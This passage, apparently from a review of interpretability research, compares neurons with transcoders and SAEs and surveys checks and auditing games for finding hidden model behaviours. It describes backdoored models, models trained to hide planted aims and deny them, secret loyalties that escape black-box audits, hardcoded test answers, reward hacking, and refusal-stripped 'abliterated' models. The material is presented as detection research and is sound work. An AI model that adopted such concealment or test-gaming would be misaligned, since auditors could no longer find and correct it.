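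The features that copy neurons are also the most reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, about 22,000 appeared in both, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. The layer has 10,240 neurons with two poles each, or 20,480 poles. Each transcoder therefore had about fifty times as many features as the layer has poles, but the number of features that appeared in both was only slightly larger than the number of poles.

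Some of these copies matter to the model's behaviour. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Transcoders for that layer contained matching features, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, which meets the standard of use for one narrow task.

Neurons did worse in two respects. First, when the researchers kept only the strongest few dozen poles per layer, the uncorrected output was a worse reconstruction than a constant average. They had to train a linear map to correct it, though this is a much smaller job than training a dictionary. After the correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders. Second, neurons were poor at representing specific phrases. When the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases,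 the transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. The figure for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, probably because it has so many more of them.

The copies are rare in early layers, so transcoders may be more useful there. The main results also cover only dense models, while most of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts.

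### The claim that 90% of poles have one main job

Cammarata's essay reports "preliminary audits" of the open-weight Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles. If the estimate holds for the whole model, between 66,000 and 131,000 poles are not yet understood.

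The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each has one job if only strong activations count, but might have several if weak ones are included. The results also vary with the depth of the layer and with choices such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Using strong activations alone, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, based on relatively small samples.

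Errors in the judging could make the figure too high or too low. A tool that looked only at the text before each activation sometimes reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. But judges may also count unrelated jobs as related, because a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two subjects.

Cammarata's main explanation for the odd cases is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Tracking the neuron through training tests this explanation, because the intermediate step has to appear in the right order. A further check would be to mix texts from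 two different poles and see how often judges who don't know the source still find a single function. If they often do, the 90% figure means little.

This meets the standard of decoding at most, because knowing which texts activate a pole does not show what the model does with it. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the single score is only a rough guide, included because early readers wanted a number.

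Cammarata also reports that audits gave similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. This would be the most important result, since no model near that size has a full suite of SAEs. But the essay leaves the details to a companion paper, and the one Goodfire published in November is about a model with 35 billion parameters. The claim about K3 is worth testing, but it is too early to rely on it.

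### Predicting when a neuron will fire

The companion paper contains the most careful experiments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the rest to zero:

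(4,096 − 320) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 92.2%

The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which Tigges and colleagues call modest. By the 2020 scaling estimate used in the previous section, making up that rise takes 1.029²⁰ ≈ 1.8 times as much training computation. This is a noticeable increase, though much smaller than the one needed to offset inserting OpenAI's SAE into GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because that SAE had to reconstruct everything passing through one point in the model, while ablating weak neurons leaves the residual stream and the attention heads alone.

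This experiment meets none of the five standards because it doesn't involve reading any neuron. It is still useful because it shows which activations researchers can mostly ignore. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and those activations are also the easiest to describe.

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different roles a neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is a better way to count roles than judging whether two texts seem related, because it depends on what the model computes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

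They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, among strong activations. Inserting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron.
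- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes detection fairly easy, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The accuracy is also a poor guide to how often the judge would be right when it flags a passage in ordinary use. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of the passages on which a neuron fires strongly and 95% of those on which it doesn't, and the neuron fires strongly on one passage in 100. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, would be right. A harder and more informative test would use passages that are close to the neuron's subject but do not activate it.

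The 73% is a share of the most that any simulation could repair. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could remove 0.008 of that, a simulation that achieved 73% of this maximum would remove about 0.0058, or 58% of the neuron's total effect. This is still the strongest of the three tests. It connects the description to the model's own predictions, so it partly meets the standard of use, at least for strong activations.

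Input synthesis is the clearest case of prediction, because the text is new and a wrong description would probably fail to produce a record activation. But it tests only whether the description names something that activates the neuron, so a description that omits a second kind of input that activates it could easily pass. All three tests also measure only how well we can predict one neuron's activity, while an auditor usually needs to predict what the whole model will do.

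### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the token "John" more likely when it is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. Its existing automatic description is based on those inputs and does not mention John.

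In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example to argue that researchers should look at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They read a neuron's contribution by applying the J-lens, described earlier, to the vector the neuron writes. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

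In a circuit of 200 neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues found for grammatical agreement, a rate of 1% would mean about two such cases, which a researcher could examine by hand. However, the J-lens only recognises concepts that have a single-token name, so it could miss part of what a neuron adds. The rate also covers only neurons that add more than one concept at once, so it excludes a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

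Shone and Dunlap also tested the other two objections to neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, researchers can use one vocabulary for neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms that facts are spread across neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still follow how the model recalls it.

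These experiments switch neurons off or move their outputs rather than only recording activations, so they meet the standard of use for the cases tested. They don't meet the standard of full mechanism, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how earlier layers computed that John was the answer.

### The dispute over superposition

If most neurons have one job, that counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Part of the original evidence for that idea was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

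The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons should put unrelated concepts into the same neuron, as long as they don't interfere. Cammarata instead expects neurons to become coarser, so that one car neuron covers many kinds of car. Cammarata trained versions of a modified InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found coarser neurons in the small ones, not mixtures of unrelated concepts. The modifications, which were designed to help deep layers learn, turned a last layer with almost no interpretable neurons into one where 99 to 100% were easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. This is good evidence that the original architecture made that layer hard to interpret, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does.

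Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, provided that the model is well trained and close to full capacity. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably cost more than it was worth. Another is that the residual stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers:

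458,752 ÷ 4,096 = 112 neurons for every dimension

Even if each neuron had only one function, the neurons' output directions could not all be at right angles to each other. Linsefors also notes that a method for decomposing a model's parameters found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. If those layers performed many more computations than they had neurons, we would expect more active pieces than neurons, assuming the method found all the pieces.

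A model can store more facts than it has neurons even without superposition. It can represent each fact with a combination of neurons that have their own meanings, much as a few letters can spell many words. A set of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million possible combinations of three. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over related neurons is consistent with this explanation.

Other evidence counts against rejecting superposition completely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", one layer used three polysemantic neurons instead of one neuron for red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner result. Weaker activations also covered a mixture of subjects more often for neurons than for transcoder features.

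Linsefors's position fits the evidence best, but it also limits what the return to neurons can achieve. Clean neurons would weaken the case for transcoders, which replace the feed-forward layer, much more than the case for SAEs on the residual stream, where the overlap remains.

### More neurons for every token

A model can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are easy to understand, if each prediction depends on too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open-weight models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, each needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the limit used in Goodfire's experiment.

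Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons in the model grew much faster than the share fell:

Gemma 3 270M: 36,900 neurons × 37.9% ≈ 14,000

Gemma 3 27B: 1.33 million neurons × 21.5% ≈ 286,000

The same happened in every family of dense models that the group tested, though to very different extents.

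| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase could come from the test. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, but it may matter for a family like Granite.

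Cammarata's claim is about individual neurons and this one is about how many a model needs at once, so both can be true. Together they are less encouraging than the 90% alone. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs for a token were not understood, the token would depend on about 8,600 unexplained neurons. A single behaviour can depend on far fewer, as the 200-neuron circuit for grammatical agreement shows, but someone trying to rule out a hidden behaviour does not know which neurons to read.

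The group's second criticism is about what Goodfire counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Its 512 neurons all stayed on, so the share that the model actually kept was:

(320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

This is more than twice the 7.8% implied by the headline figure. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be removed, the model needed 12%. Activity is still concentrated in a minority of neurons on either count, but the published figure understates the size of that minority.

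The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will activate most strongly on mostly legal text, whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a generic clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not repeated this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and the criticism may not apply there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The group's next project is to test the 90% figure itself with new labels.

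### Text that the tests left out

Every result in this section comes from running a model on text and recording what its neurons do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text could determine the results. The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, all of them the sort of unusual input that auditors care most about: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, documents developers use to shape a model's character, and attempts to get around its safeguards.

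The worry has some precedent in a 2021 study, cited by Shone and Dunlap, in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Circuit tracing had a similar problem with the scrambled request in the previous section. Neurons have one advantage here because they have activations on any text and leave no error term. But a label based on ordinary text may be wrong for scrambled text, and the activations would not reveal the mistake.

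testingthewaters also suggests a simple test, which is whether an explanation tells people more about what a model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. A neuron for Colorado does badly on this test, because anyone can see that a prompt mentions Colorado. The "John" neuron does better, because the question about the Gospel need not contain the name.

The choice of text also determines whether a search meets the standard of coverage, which is that finding nothing should be evidence that nothing is there. Even across ten billion tokens, a neuron that responds only to a secret trigger would never activate strongly if the trigger didn't appear. Its description would then be based on weak, accidental activations, and it could be given a harmless label or counted among the few per cent of neurons that nobody understands.

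## Testing whether a reading is true

A label such as "detects Colorado" and a paragraph written by a natural language autoencoder are both hypotheses about a model. Before relying on either, a researcher can run a series of checks that each catch a different mistake. Researchers can also test a whole method by hiding something in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what was hidden can use the method to find it.

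### Giving a probe a meaningless task

Suppose a probe can tell nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy using a model's activations. The activations almost certainly reveal which word the model is processing, so the probe may have memorised which words are nouns. In that case, the knowledge of grammar is in the probe, not the model.

A control task measures how much the probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word a random label, such as A for "canoe" and B for "river", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels in new sentences. The model can't have learned labels that someone has just made up, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

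selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the probe scores 92% on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% on the real task and 65% on the random one has a selectivity of 30 points, so it is better evidence despite its lower accuracy. Barez and colleagues discuss control tasks and the worry that complex probes can learn too much by themselves. That worry is greater for activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, since each contains a whole language model.

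### Repeating the method on an untrained network

A method can also produce convincing results that have nothing to do with what the model learned. Researchers check for this by running the same method on a network with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the open-weight Pythia models. In many settings, SAEs trained on random networks reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on the real models, and automatic explanations of their features scored about as well too.

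A network with random weights still receives real text, so one of its features might respond only to the word "river". The label "river" would then be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely and measuring how abstract the features are. For instance, a feature that responds to rivers in any language would be much harder to get from random weights.

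A high explanation score therefore means little until someone subtracts the random network's score. The difference can be small, as it was for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B in the previous section.

### Reading the text instead

A true reading may still add nothing to what the conversation already shows, so researchers should compare it with an ordinary language model's guesses from the text alone.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering a model's output and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Google DeepMind's SAE classifiers also performed worse than plain probes. Both results count against using SAEs for steering and classification, but neither shows that the features have wrong labels.

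### Changing the state, and checking for damage

The checks so far do not show that the model uses the state. To show that, researchers have to change the state and see how the model's behaviour changes, as described in the section on what counts as understanding. They also need to compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction will alter a model's behaviour.

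In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues made this comparison on 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They built a direction from the same six questions that Anthropic used in its almost perfect detector for backdoors in closed models. Pushing the models along this direction switched off the backdoor no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

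More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction that makes them refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, some of which have been downloaded millions of times. Anyone who altered a model this way could also have added a backdoor.

A failed intervention doesn't prove the reading false. The direction might track the backdoor without causing it, or the researchers might have intervened in the wrong layer. A successful intervention can also mislead if it breaks the model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model that refused 60% of questions about made-up things and answered every question about real ones correctly. The table shows what happened when the researchers switched off attention in some of the later layers.

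| Attention switched off | Refused questions about made-up things | Correct answers about real things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| Layers 17 to 25 | 75% | 95% |
| Layers 13 to 25 | 5% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model in the last row had stopped working altogether, so the refusal results in that row do not show that layers 13 to 16 contain the mechanism for refusing. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so researchers should also read some written answers.

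### Trying data of a different kind

A reading can pass every check above and still depend on a quirk of the examples. For instance, a probe meant to detect spiders might respond to the word "webs" instead. Testing it on a riddle about spiders that never mentions webs, or on a sentence about web pages, would expose the problem, but testing it on more nature writing would not.

The drop can be large. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts for training models to explain their own answers. The method brought an improvement of 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a planted hint, such as a suggested answer, but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

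### Hiding something for auditors to find

All these checks start from a particular reading, but an auditor usually starts with only a model. Researchers therefore also run tests with a known answer, called auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which three of four human teams found the hidden aim of a closed model, using SAEs among other techniques. In another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Games with people yield few results, though, because a team that has seen the answer can't play again.

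Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an AI agent and built 56 test models from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They used 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Conversations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
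- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained each model not to confess. A milder version of this training rewarded evasive answers, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

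The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model, set the model's instructions and, depending on the experiment, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

### What internal access added

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools also passed 50%. One supplied the first words of the model's reply, and the other had the model write the user's next message.

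Five tools used the model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the behaviour was planted and hidden | Average effect of an internal tool, compared with chat | Text-continuation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder training | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents, stronger training | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
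| Conversations, milder training | Almost no change | Modest gain |
| Conversations, stronger training | 3.8 points worse | Gain of 2.1 points at most |

The averages are a little unfair to internal tools, because one of them was actively harmful. Steering the model towards honesty made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In the first row, this tool did 11 points worse than chat. For the average gain to be 6.7 points, the other four must have gained about 11 points each on average:

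(5 × 6.7 + 11) ÷ 4 ≈ 11

That is a real benefit, but the text-continuation tool gained 46 points on the same models. The small losses in the other rows may be due to chance, since each row covers only 14 models.

Individual cases show the same pattern. One document-trained model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of the two best black-box tools for this model. No internal tool revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but it showed when the model had to write users' messages, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

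Open weights help even with these black-box tools, because someone running a downloaded model controls its exact input. They can drop the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply. A company that hosts a closed model can block both.

Sheshadri and colleagues partly defend the internal tools, noting that the agent often received useful evidence but failed to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. SAEs revealed features in that model for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoding. A better auditor might have done so. The researchers also took the readings for three of the internal tools from 50 generic prompts, which may never have activated a narrow behaviour.

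The evidence from closed models is more favourable. As described earlier, auditors using a natural language autoencoder found the cause of a planted flaw in Claude Haiku 3.5 without access to its training data. But AuditBench is the broader test, and on its models, access to internals usually helped less than a better way of asking questions.

### Neurons as detectors and auditing tools

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons, which need no extra training, could replace trained tools in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatically generated descriptions of them, and J-lens readouts of what each neuron adds.

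They first used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for passages with a similar meaning, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The result is useful because it includes the right baselines. It suggests that neurons are a good first choice when there are no labelled examples, but that it is better to train a classifier when there are.

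Steering behaviour with neurons also worked about as well as steering with trained methods. This may be less impressive than it seems, because one trained method, the SAE, did badly against simple baselines in Wu and colleagues' tests.

For the audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors;
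- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general;
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find what was hidden. Some of the methods examine the weights, which fine-tuning changes whether or not anyone types a secret trigger. This partly avoids the problem that a neuron for the trigger may never activate on test text. Fine-tuning also tended to reuse neurons' existing functions, so labels made for the original model may often still apply to a derivative.

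Their last experiment makes a stronger case for examining a model's internals. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and they measure success by how far its score drops on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through something resembling a backdoor. A test score alone can't show whether knowledge was removed or only hidden. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them and might recover what was hidden.

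### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Nearly all these audits look for something that researchers added through brief extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations. Simply comparing the activations before and after this training is enough to reveal the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that an agent with this comparison identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

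This is one of the clearest benefits of internal access, and it suits the many derivatives of open-weight models, because the original models are usually available too. It helps much less with a behaviour that arose during the developer's initial training. Most developers publish only the final weights, so there may be no earlier copy to compare. The behaviour may also have developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned, and nobody will have written 40,000 documents describing it.

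*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four internal methods and found that how readable a planted behaviour is also depends strongly on the training used to plant it. It argues that benchmarks that use narrowly trained models seem to give an optimistic picture of interpretability. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied clinical models with planted biases. The J-lens revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), so an audit may look successful partly because the planting damaged the model. There is no simple correction for this, because the J-lens revealed more about a race bias in models that were more accurate in their own domain (a correlation of 0.49).

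A model may not have the behaviour that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller open-weight Qwen3-14B before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. The paper's own auditing method worked on all seven, but these models also had the most obvious behaviours.

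Planted behaviours are sometimes harder to find than natural ones, because auditing games can include a training stage designed to stop the model from revealing them. Ordinary training usually has no such stage. A success rate can only be calculated when the answer is known, as it is in these games. But the rates could be too high or too low, so they are better for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit of a real model would succeed.

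### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to get known answers without planting anything. They ran open-weight models 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real users, and had a language model pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the mistakes.

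A second agent then tried to predict the results of thousands of such experiments. It read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these tools improved the predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. This held with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, so weak agents are unlikely to explain the result.

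The readings nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but they failed because they hardly ever connected the two. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6%. The agent had to guess at causes from two ideas appearing near each other.

This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ordinary ones, but the test was limited. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. They also gave each agent a specific claim to judge, whereas the main argument for these tools is that they turn up possibilities nobody had thought of. And all the behaviours were visible in the model's responses, which favours an agent that only reads the text.

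Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is a more hopeful example. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, a growing problem in models trained to work as agents. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies it and built probes to detect it in real time. This suggests that probes can help with a problem that occurs in practice, if someone already knows what the problem looks like.

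### When an audit finds nothing

AuditBench measured success rates that can be applied to the earlier example, in which one model in ten has a hidden aim and audits never raise false alarms. The best tool had a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest models. At that rate, a clean audit would reduce the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 1.5%. The average success rate on the hardest models was 22.2%, which would reduce the chance only to about 8%. Nobody knows whether a real hidden behaviour would be more like those in the easiest models or those in the hardest.

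Even these figures overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. AuditBench allows ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how often an auditor would suspect a harmless model. A real auditor with ten suspicions would also have to decide whether any of them is true.

Running more audits is of limited help because different methods can miss the same thing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that none of five black-box techniques detected any of its test models until the auditors knew whom the models were loyal to, so before then, passing all five was no more reassuring than passing one.

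With open weights, an auditor can measure their method's success rate on the model under audit instead of relying on a rate from someone else's models. They can plant the behaviour they are worried about in copies of the model, in several ways, and see how often the method finds it. If it usually fails, they can disregard a clean result on the original. If it usually succeeds, a clean result is some evidence against that behaviour, but not against behaviours they didn't think to plant.

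## Comparing the effort on each side

Planting behaviours in copies of a model and auditing every copy takes chips, money and a lot of people's time. Developers put far more of all three into building models than anyone puts into understanding them. The difference is hard to measure because most counts cover all of AI safety or all AI funding, without separating out interpretability.

### People, papers and money

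In 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used a machine-learning classifier to estimate that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. Interpretability is only one part of safety research, but many interpretability papers have nothing to do with safety, so interpretability's share of AI papers could be higher or lower than 2%.

The most useful estimate of how many people work on safety comes from a tally that Stephen McAleese posted on LessWrong in September 2025. He listed organisations, estimated the staff at each, and arrived at about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, up from about 300 in 2022. This method probably misses people whose employers aren't known for safety work. The total is also hard to compare with the number of capabilities researchers, because some work, such as the research on word order that Potts cites, counts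 as both safety and capabilities research.

Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109.1 billion in 2024. That figure counts funding rounds, so it leaves out what Google or Meta spend from their own revenue. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, raised $50 million in April 2025, less than 0.05% of that sum. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. None of these figures shows what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own interpretability teams, which may account for most of the spending on interpretability.

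By November, Goodfire was apparently worth a good deal more. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* first reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026) repeated the news on 16 November. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks covered either an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The price suggests that a leading developer sees commercial value in interpreting models, and some of that value may lie in making them more capable. However, a price that a buyer considered should not be counted as spending on research.

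On the same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate the company's models and safeguards from within. OpenAI's rules for these assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The rules will be needed because an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has an obvious reason to be lenient.

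### The compute for tools and for models

Interpretability tools need little computing power compared with the models they are used to study. The Allen Institute used 1,024 chips for 56 days, or about 1.38 million chip-hours, to build its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reinforcement learning for the natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size, took 576 chip-hours ($1,152 at $2 per chip-hour), about 1/2,400 as much. The autoencoder covers only one layer, but building one for each of Gemma's 62 layers would still take under 3% of the Allen Institute's total.

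Google's first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, which is towards the high end of these ratios. All the ratios compare one tool with one successful training run and leave out failed experiments on both sides.

People's time is scarcer, since reading even one circuit takes hours. If language models could do the reading, progress in capabilities would also speed up interpretability.

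### From labelling neurons to running experiments

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4, a closed model, passages of text along with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second run of GPT-4 used only this description to guess the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. If the real activations on four tokens were 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the guesses were 0, 10, 0 and 2, the score would be about 0.95.

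The researchers used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. The scores may have been low because the neurons were hard to describe or because GPT-4 was bad at describing them. Later results on neurons suggest that GPT-4's limitations mattered more than people thought at the time.

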